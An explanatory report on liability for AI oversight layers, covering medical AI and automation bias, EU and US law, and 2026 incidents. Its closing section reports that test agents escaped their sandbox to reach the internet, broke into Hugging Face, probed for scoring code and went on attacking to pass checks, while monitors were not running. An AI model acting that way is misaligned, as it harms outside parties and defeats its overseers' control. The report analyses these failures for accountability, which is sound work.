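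According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the taskforce suggests that the developer of scan-reading software may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect, and harmful. The British breast-screening study could help a patient prove that the errors are hard to detect. A developer that had read the study would struggle to argue that it expected radiologists to catch whatever its software missed.

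Doctors' representatives still worry about who will be liable for defective AI. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports a warning from the Medical Protection Society that clinicians could bear all the liability, partly because product liability law does not clearly cover such AI. Members of the National AI Commission, which advises on regulating AI in British healthcare, agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption. The commission published its recommendations in September 2026, and a government response is to follow.

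American regulation also relies on doctors to check the software. In 2016 Congress exempted some advisory software from the rules for medical devices, but not software that analyses medical images. To qualify, the software must let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. The experiment with CORA casts some doubt on this condition, since doctors who could see the sources still followed wrong advice when a source seemed to support it.

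### What mock jurors decide

Juries decide many of the American malpractice cases that reach trial, so their reactions matter as well as legal doctrine. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested four versions of the chemotherapy case on 2,000 US adults, each of whom read one. The AI recommended either the standard dose or five times as much, the doctor followed or rejected the advice, and the patient was always harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with adults in the United States and Germany. It also included German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

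Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means the doctor is less likely to be liable.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows standard advice | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Rejects standard advice | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Follows non-standard advice | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
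| Rejects non-standard advice | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

US adults in 2020 rated following non-standard advice slightly higher than rejecting it, and the later groups rated the two about equally. If participants had reasoned as the 2019 analysis predicts, they would have rated following such advice well below rejecting it. Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice.

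So fear of juries may be a weaker reason to ignore AI than Price and colleagues suggested. But the participants rated reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict, and they heard no competing experts. Doctors also act on what they believe about the law, and few will have read these experiments.

The radiology studies asked more directly about liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. One involved bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. These are the shares of participants who sided with the patient in that case:

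| What participants heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. Disagreeing with the AI hurt the radiologist a lot, while agreeing with it helped only a little unless participants also knew the AI's error rate.

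According to Bernstein, people tend to think AI gets everything right, and they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes errors. This doesn't explain as well why disclosing an error rate also helped a radiologist who agreed with the AI. Perhaps participants concluded that a bleed must be hard to see if even a usually reliable system misses it.

The team later used the same case to test whether the number of times the radiologist read the scan affected jurors' judgments. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors found fault when the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality. Reading every scan twice would also use some of the time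 hospitals hope to save with AI.

Automation bias and the threat of a lawsuit both push radiologists towards agreeing with an AI that flags an abnormality. Accepting every flag would protect a radiologist from the most damaging kind of case in Bernstein's study but would send more healthy people for further scans and biopsies.

Doctors and the public disagree somewhat about who should answer for errors made with medical AI. *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) surveyed both groups and found that most people in each held the physician responsible, though the public did so more often (66% to 57%). Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the vendor responsible (44% to 33%).

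### Alerts that are usually wrong

Hospital software also warns staff about dangerous prescriptions and patients who may be getting worse. If most warnings are false, staff start to dismiss them without reading them, a problem called alert fatigue. The same thing happened to the testers who approved an AI agent's commands.

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez cites a study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model caught only a third of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The study covered accuracy but not lawsuits, so we have to infer from ordinary negligence principles how a court might treat a doctor who ignored an alert.

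If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking a hundred would take more than eight hours and identify 12 patients with sepsis, or one for every 42 minutes of work. That seems worthwhile for a condition that can kill, so a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have a weak defence. A doctor who examined the patient and found a better explanation for the symptoms would have a much stronger defence, even if the alert turned out to be right.

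The hospital also has responsibilities. Individual doctors see alerts one patient at a time and can't easily tell how often the system is wrong across thousands of patients. The hospital and the vendor can measure this, and they control the threshold for an alert. NHS Resolution advises organisations to monitor whether performance drifts over time, and to document their thresholds and how they govern changes to them. If a hospital knows that staff are ignoring an alarm and leaves it unchanged, it shouldn't be able to blame only the person who dismissed it.

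### When software suspends an insulin pump

Automated insulin delivery software usually acts with no doctor present. A person with type 1 diabetes wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and a controller adjusts the dose every few minutes. Many systems also suspend insulin when glucose is low or likely to become low, because a severe low can cause a seizure or death. This safety function is roughly equivalent to firm B's emergency stop on the delivery robot, although one company often makes both the controller and the safety function, and not every controller learns from data.

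If glucose is at 110 milligrams per decilitre and falling by 2 a minute, it will reach a dangerously low 50 in half an hour. Suspending the pump does not remove insulin already in the body, which will keep working for hours. Like the robot's overseer, the software therefore has to act well before the danger arrives.

Stopping the insulin can also cause harm. If the wearer rolls onto the sensor while asleep, the sensor may give a falsely low reading and the software may stop the insulin unnecessarily. Too long without insulin can make the wearer seriously ill.

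A sleeping wearer can't reasonably be the human supervisor. The doctor should answer for choosing a suitable patient and sensible settings, and the wearer for ignoring an alarm while awake. The manufacturers are responsible for most of what happens while the wearer sleeps. There may be several of them, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised sensors, pumps and controllers that work with other firms' products. If the sensor's maker changes how the sensor filters readings, an unaltered controller may give a different dose.

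A fault outside the dosing software can also stop the insulin. In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of its iPhone app that could crash and restart repeatedly, draining the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths. Testing the controller and the suspension function together would not have been enough to find this fault, because it was in the app.

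### What a recorded warning changes

Suppose an AI flags a possible brain bleed on a scan, and one minute later the radiologist dismisses the flag and reports the scan as normal. The radiologist can no longer argue that nothing had pointed to a bleed. A court would ask whether a reasonable radiologist could have dismissed the flag, and it may doubt that one minute was enough time for a second reading.

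A dismissed AI warning does not prove negligence. If most warnings are false, most dismissals are correct, and the patient must still show that acting on this warning would probably have prevented the harm. NHS Resolution advises clinicians to record their reasons for following or overriding an AI. A useful reason is specific to the patient, such as that the bright area also appeared on last year's scan. "The AI is often wrong" is less useful because it could apply to any warning, and a reason that the software fills in automatically is less useful still.

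The same records can also be used as evidence against the hospital. If staff dismissed 4,000 flags last month, most of them within two seconds, managers had evidence that the warnings had stopped working. They could have changed the threshold, hired more staff or switched to better software.

If firm B's overseer could only advise, firm A's policy could keep driving despite an alarm. The policy cannot give a reason of its own for doing so, so whoever gave it the final say would need good evidence for that choice, such as tests showing that stopping for these alarms caused more accidents than it prevented. That party would also deserve less leniency than a radiologist with a minute to decide, because it had months to test the policy's response to alarms.

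If firm C's remote supervisor overrides a warning and the robot then hits someone, the supervisor should usually bear more blame than for missing a hazard that nobody had flagged. This assumes, as with the robot on the tram tracks, that the supervisor could see the reason for the warning.

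## Which laws cover AI oversight layers, and whom do they hold to account?

If the delivery robot's supervisor overrides a warning and somebody gets hurt, two separate kinds of law may apply. Oversight rules set the checks a system must have, and regulators can enforce them even if no accident has happened. Liability rules determine who compensates the victim, and a firm can owe damages even if it followed every oversight rule.

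The European Union has new laws of both kinds. The United States relies mainly on ordinary liability law, although a few states also require the largest AI developers to file reports or undergo audits. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts say US law may not cover rogue AI agents.

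### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Suppose a company deploys an AI agent to screen job applicants, and a second model blocks rejections that look discriminatory. Under Article 14, the agent's provider must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

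- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because an employee who needs a manager's permission to reverse a rejection can spot the agent's mistakes but can't correct them.

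The firm that makes the second model also has duties if it supplies the agent's provider. Under Article 25, the two firms must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. An amendment of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets authorities fine firms that break this rule. That gives some legal force to the exchange of information that firms A and B need, but the rule doesn't cover a deployer that buys the second model separately and adds it later. In that case, perhaps nobody has tested the two models together.

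### A legal duty about automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. The article requires providers to make supervisors aware of automation bias. But deployers control many of the causes, such as workload and training, and Article 26 does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together, so that deployers share the duty as far as they control the causes.

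A provider's cheapest way to comply would be to put a warning on the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this inadequate because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The medical evidence gives this view some support, since wrong advice from ChatGPT misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI.

A breach would be difficult to prove. One wrong decision does not show bias, because the supervisor may have misjudged the case. Psychologists usually need many decisions to detect a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look at what the supervisors were told and how quickly they decided.

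Some decisions have no agreed right answer. In one of the paper's examples, a provider treats recruitment software as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software selects three out of ten women and four out of ten men, so it fails the test because the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. A supervisor might still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not require either of them to use the 80% threshold.

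Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider afraid of a fine might design its system to make supervisors doubt everything, and that overruling a correct output can hurt people too.

### Can an automated overseer provide human oversight?

An automated overseer cannot satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the article requires oversight by "natural persons". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore treats automated warning systems as optional tools for human overseers.

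Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that a human must be able to override the system but need not be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that a person who approves every decision without thinking provides no meaningful oversight. Someone who watches from outside the process and is prepared to step in may protect people better. So an automated overseer that blocks the clearest dangers and refers doubtful cases to a trained person could be part of a compliant system.

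Complying is harder when an agent acts too fast or too often for anyone to step in. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. Baum and colleagues think that people can exercise oversight in advance by setting the terms on which the agent works, and that this is compatible with Article 14. On that view, an automated overseer could enforce limits a person has chosen. This seems plausible for a limit the person understands, such as a top speed or a spending cap. It is less convincing if the overseer is a learned model and nobody can state exactly what it will block.

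*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes permission from authority. An overseer can deny an agent permission to act, but the paper argues that the right person must also make an informed judgement about consequential actions before they happen. Checking afterwards may be too late for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a payment.

The same paper gives a good reason to have an automated overseer. Training may teach an agent to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it, so some limits have to come from outside the agent. The paper also cites a legal scholar's warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", an idea similar to Elish's moral crumple zone.

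Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, likewise combines human and technical controls. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do, decide which actions need a person's approval, and add technical safeguards. The framework is voluntary, but a court could treat it as evidence of good practice.

### Later dates, and a separate route for robots

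The July 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A provider that has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A learning agent that its developer often updates may lose this exemption quickly, while an unchanged overseer could keep it for years.

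Different rules will probably apply to the delivery robot, because the amendment removes machinery from the direct scope of Articles 14 and 26. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes that regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

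The amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery requirements must reflect. The list includes Article 14 but not Article 26. The robot's manufacturer will therefore have to make human oversight possible, but unless the Commission goes further, these rules will not require firm C to provide a competent supervisor who has enough time. That duty would have to come from other law, such as negligence or national traffic rules. The omission is significant because firm C decides how many robots each supervisor watches.

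The amendment also clarifies that the term "safety component" includes any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which describes firm B's overseer. It also includes any component whose failure would endanger them, so firm A's policy probably qualifies too. Neither firm could avoid this definition just by calling its product a convenience feature. But if firm B's overseer is a fixed braking formula written by engineers, it may not count as AI, and then only the general machinery rules would apply.

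### Who pays under the EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to a chart by the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2024), it covers AI systems and online services, but not free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. The directive also applies to intangible components, so it covers both firm A's policy and firm B's overseer.

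The European Union's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) imposes strict liability and treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and how the product works with others that people can be expected to use with it. If a product is meant to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to do so. Firm B therefore cannot defend itself when its overseer misses a danger by saying that the overseer didn't cause it.

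The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts have to make certain presumptions in the victim's favour. The defendant can try to rebut them.

| What the victim shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect | Firm A won't hand over the log of its policy's proposals |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | The robot lacks a required obstacle detector |
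| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | A defect | The robot drives into a wall in good light |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | A robot with faulty brakes runs over a foot |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The likely defect, link or both | Experts can't explain why the policy ignored a pedestrian |

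Manufacturers also remain responsible for software after the sale. They can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from software or an update the manufacturer controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. In the earlier example, firm B could not rely on the safety of the original version after it raised its speed cap near pedestrians.

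A large enough change can make a product legally new, and DataGuidance explains that the change can come from an update or from continued learning. So a robot sold in 2025 might come under the new directive if an update in 2027 substantially modifies it.

### When the policy and the overseer both fail

Suppose firm C has the robots built for it and puts its own name on them. The directive's definition of a manufacturer, as quoted by DataGuidance, includes such a firm. Firm C is then both the manufacturer and the deployer of the robots, and firms A and B are component manufacturers.

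In February 2027, one of these new robots drives into a pedestrian on a well-lit crossing. Firm A's policy failed to recognise her, and firm B's overseer raised no alarm. She breaks her hip and loses €90,000.

The pedestrian can claim against firm C without finding out which component failed. Driving into someone on a well-lit crossing looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume that the robot was defective. She can also claim against A and B if their components were defective and made the robot defective. Firms found liable would be jointly and severally liable for her €90,000.

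Firms A and B would probably blame each other, but this would not reduce what either owes her. However, a component manufacturer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. Firm B might use this defence if firm C had told it to ignore any obstacle that only one sensor detected.

The firms could also argue that the remote supervisor should have stopped the robot. The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage. In June 2026, a German court rejected a similar argument in a case about Google's AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court held Google liable despite its defence that users can check the answers themselves. That case was about published information rather than physical injury, but the firms expected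 the supervisor to catch their mistakes, much as Google expected its users to.

If firm C pays her and the shares are the same as in the earlier tram example, B's share is €27,000 and C's is €18,000. Firm C could normally recover B's share from B, but the directive allows a manufacturer to waive its claim against a small software supplier by contract. If firm C had signed such a waiver, it would bear both shares itself, a total of €45,000.

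The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not damage to data used for professional purposes. If a monitor fails to stop a coding agent from deleting a company's customer records, the company will have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

### What still depends on national law

According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. Courts there would instead apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible. The same accident could therefore have different legal results in two member states.

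Negligence claims also remain under national law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence involving AI easier to prove, because it saw no prospect of agreement. This matters most when the deployer is not the manufacturer. If firm C had bought finished robots and then overloaded its supervisor, the tram passenger who broke a wrist would have to prove firm C's carelessness under national rules, without the product directive's presumptions.

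### AB 316 and ordinary American law

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Matthias's argument that nobody controlled a learning machine is therefore not a defence by itself.

But under AB 316, the victim still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for a claim. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. Firm A cannot defend itself by saying that its policy chose to enter the crossing, but it can still say that firm B's overseer should have stopped the policy. When several firms are involved, the law may do little more than lead them to blame each other instead of the machine.

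Negligence claims are difficult when an AI agent does something that nobody asked for. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' carelessness does not help, because an AI agent is not legally an employee. The victim has to find a careless decision by a person or company, such as giving the agent too much access. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies legally responsible for what their systems do.

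A claim that a product was defective may not require proof of carelessness, but American courts have not settled when software alone counts as a product. Software inside a robot is easier to classify as a product than an agent that people use through a website.

The American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of product liability law also has a rule for component makers. Under this rule, firm B could be liable if its overseer was itself defective, or if firm B took a substantial part in fitting the overseer into the robot and the combination was defective. So if firm B's engineers help adjust the overseer to firm A's policy, they may make the robot safer but also increase firm B's legal risk.

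Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes that liability should follow control, as it does in British law on automated vehicles. It sorts AI agents into five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the two lowest levels, and liability would shift towards developers as agents become more autonomous.

The principle is sensible, but the classification divides everyone into developers and users, so it is unclear where a separate firm that supplies the overseer belongs. An overseer also complicates the levels, because it can restrict an agent's actions without giving the user more control.

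### Reporting and audit duties for the largest developers

Several American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. These laws are unlikely to apply to firms A, B and C, but they do affect the monitoring systems that large AI companies use on their own agents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers the risk of a model used inside the company circumventing oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer may therefore have to report that its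 overseer was deceived even if nobody was hurt. It would often not have to report that the overseer failed to recognise a dangerous command.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

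At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before knowing exactly what the auditors will check.

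Breaking a voluntary commitment is not automatically illegal, but a victim's lawyers could cite the commitment as evidence of what a careful company would do. A regulator could also argue that a company misled the public by promising an audit it never arranged.

None of these measures compensates a victim by itself. But a victim who can obtain an audit or incident report may be able to use it in a lawsuit to show that a company knew its monitor had a weakness. The 2026 lawsuits and investigations over escaped AI agents will test how much such knowledge matters.

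### Should a certificate protect a developer?

Some lawmakers want to reward developers who submit to independent checks. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the legislature.

Supporters of this approach argue that it would give developers a clear standard to meet, and that expert verifiers could update it faster than lawmakers can. Without such a standard, a jury may have to decide years later whether a monitoring system was good enough, after hearing expert witnesses who disagree.

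However, a complete defence would leave the victim to bear the loss even if the verifier had made a mistake. Developers who choose and pay their own verifiers may also prefer lenient ones. A weaker protection would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise. Courts could also treat the certificate only as evidence, as American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation.

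A certificate for a learning agent and an overseer should cover the two in combination, because a policy that is safe with one version of an overseer may be dangerous with another. A developer that changes the combination the verifier approved should lose its legal protection.

The EU directive gives manufacturers much less protection. Breaking a relevant safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect, and following the rules protects a manufacturer from liability only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

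### What auditors and overseer vendors owe

An auditor has a contract with the company it audits but usually not with the people that company's product might hurt. American courts have sometimes let injured people sue certifiers anyway. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal of approval. A California court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, but not for strict liability, because the publisher hadn't made or sold the shoes.

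The European courts faced a similar problem after a French company, PIP, filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine devices, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court said national law would determine whether patients could claim compensation from the certifier.

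By analogy, an AI auditor may not have to find every flaw in a monitoring system, but it should follow up on signs of trouble. If the logs show that staff disable the overseer every Friday, the auditor shouldn't approve the system after testing it only on a Tuesday. The auditor's contract should also give it access to the logs so that it can find such signs.

The overseer's vendor is more closely connected to the accident because its product acts while the agent is running. It may be liable as a component maker, or for failing to test its product or warn about known weaknesses. It may still be liable if it supplies the overseer as an online service, because the definition of an economic operator in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* includes providers of related services.

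American law has another route, known as negligent undertaking. A firm that agrees to provide a safety service for someone else can be liable for carelessness that leads to physical harm to a third person. The victim must also show one of these things:

- the carelessness increased the risk;
- the firm had taken over a duty that its customer owed the victim;
- the harm happened because the customer or the victim relied on the service.

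For example, firm C might remove its bumper sensors because firm B has promised that the overseer will detect pedestrians. If B tested the overseer badly and it misses someone whom the sensors would have detected, a court could hold B liable because C relied on B. A contract might limit what B owes C, but it would not normally bind the pedestrian.

### When the overseer's own action does the harm

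The rules for frontier developers and the product directive's provision on safety products mainly address overseers that fail to prevent harm. The directive has no matching provision for harm a safety product causes by intervening. The cyclist who hit the robot when it stopped for a plastic bag could still argue that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Firm B would probably reply that people should expect a cautious robot to stop needlessly on occasion.

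The AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system and leave it in a safe state. For a software agent, this could mean completing or reversing a bank transfer instead of stopping halfway. But the requirement covers interruption by a person and does not directly address how an automated overseer should intervene.

The most specific rules are in the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The amended text (European Union, 2026) requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Although this wording fits the cyclist's case well, the rule covers devices that people operate, and its section excludes a machine's travelling function. Moving machines must instead brake safely under all the conditions their design allows for. The cyclist could argue that a sudden stop in a cycle lane fails this test, although the regulation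 doesn't mention traffic behind the machine.

The regulation also restricts what a remote supervisor can do. For a robot like firm C's, the supervisor may only start it, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state to avoid other risks, and must be able to see where it is moving. The supervisor could therefore move the robot off the tram tracks, but the robot must keep performing its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. So if the overseer mistakes a plastic bag for a child, it might keep the robot on the tracks, and the supervisor cannot overrule it.

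These rules also make it harder to switch off or change the overseer. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the operators nor the machine may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Firm B could not let its overseer learn to ignore plastic bags if it might then also ignore small children.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also allow data about their software's safety decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year. The data could show whether the overseer stopped for a bag or a child. However, the regulation provides for the recording only so that manufacturers can prove to the authorities that they comply. The cyclist would need a court to order disclosure, and the court might first have to decide whether that restriction prevents it from doing so.

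American negligence law may treat harmful interventions more strictly than failures to intervene. If firm B's overseer carelessly stops the robot in front of the cyclist, firm B has increased the risk, which satisfies one of the conditions for negligent undertaking. A pedestrian whom the overseer missed may instead have to prove that firm B had taken over firm C's duty, or that somebody relied on the overseer. The cyclist could therefore have the simpler negligence claim, though a design-defect claim would probably be easier for the pedestrian than for the cyclist.

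## Who has been held to account when safeguards on AI agents failed?

Courts have barely begun to apply these laws to software agents. Three incidents in 2026 have led to a lawsuit, a possible EU investigation, public criticism and changes the companies made themselves, but no known court ruling on liability. In the first two, AI companies were testing their own agents. In the third, four companies each controlled a safeguard that could have prevented the damage.

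### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a cybersecurity exercise, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents instead exchanged messages, got online and attacked other companies' systems in search of solutions. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. About 700 agents took part, according to the legal complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

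OpenAI built the agents, set the exercise and chose the safeguards, so it has no separate overseer vendor to blame. The table follows OpenAI's chronology, except for the 27 June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but training and testing continued |
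| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to the agents and decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team repaired the affected service, and evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | The agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again | No response until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | |
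| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity at OpenAI | Staff investigated and began stopping the evaluations |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, notified the company and went public |

The handover failed in June, when a tool raised the alarm and the people who received it let the test continue. Their decision may have looked reasonable if they saw only odd messages between test programs. But another team had already seen an agent reach the internet, and OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were. Different staff had the knowledge and the authority to act on it. Firms A and C have the same problem with the delivery robot, but here it arose inside one company.

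OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff who are unsure therefore no longer have to justify interrupting an expensive test.

### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had automated overseers that might have caught the agents earlier. Some check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and others review its actions. OpenAI used the reasoning monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It had also left out protections it applies to its public products.

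OpenAI left out some safeguards because it wanted to measure what the models could do, and a safeguard that blocks an attack also hides whether the model could have carried it out. But this is a poor reason for leaving out a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, since it need not change the test result.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software environment of its public product could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the exercise. If these safeguards are as effective as OpenAI reports, its decision to run the test without them is harder to defend.

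The exercise also encouraged the agents to look for other ways to succeed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. Many already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy an additional check that OpenAI's scoring program did not perform.

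Training may have contributed too. In one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed for hidden files and scoring code, and the training process rewarded some of this behaviour. A court that looked only at the missing monitor would overlook OpenAI's earlier decisions about what to reward and whether to give agents an acceptable way to stop.

### What California alleges

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled such tests.

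OpenAI accepts many of the underlying facts. In its August account, the company concedes that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. OpenAI does not admit in these statements that it broke the law. A company spokesperson said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

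The two sides also seem to disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. The complaint says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. A group of state attorneys general gave a similar account in August in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says that its own alert led it to the agents and that it then notified Hugging Face. If OpenAI's account is right, its security monitoring worked, but far too late, because the alert came three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

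Foreseeability will probably matter more. OpenAI's staff had seen an agent get online without permission more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, though the company may not have foreseen that specific attack. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, as on the looser view discussed earlier, this is strong evidence against the company. California also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. How damning the total is depends on what counts as losing control, since an agent that opens a forbidden web page is much less alarming than one that breaks into another company.

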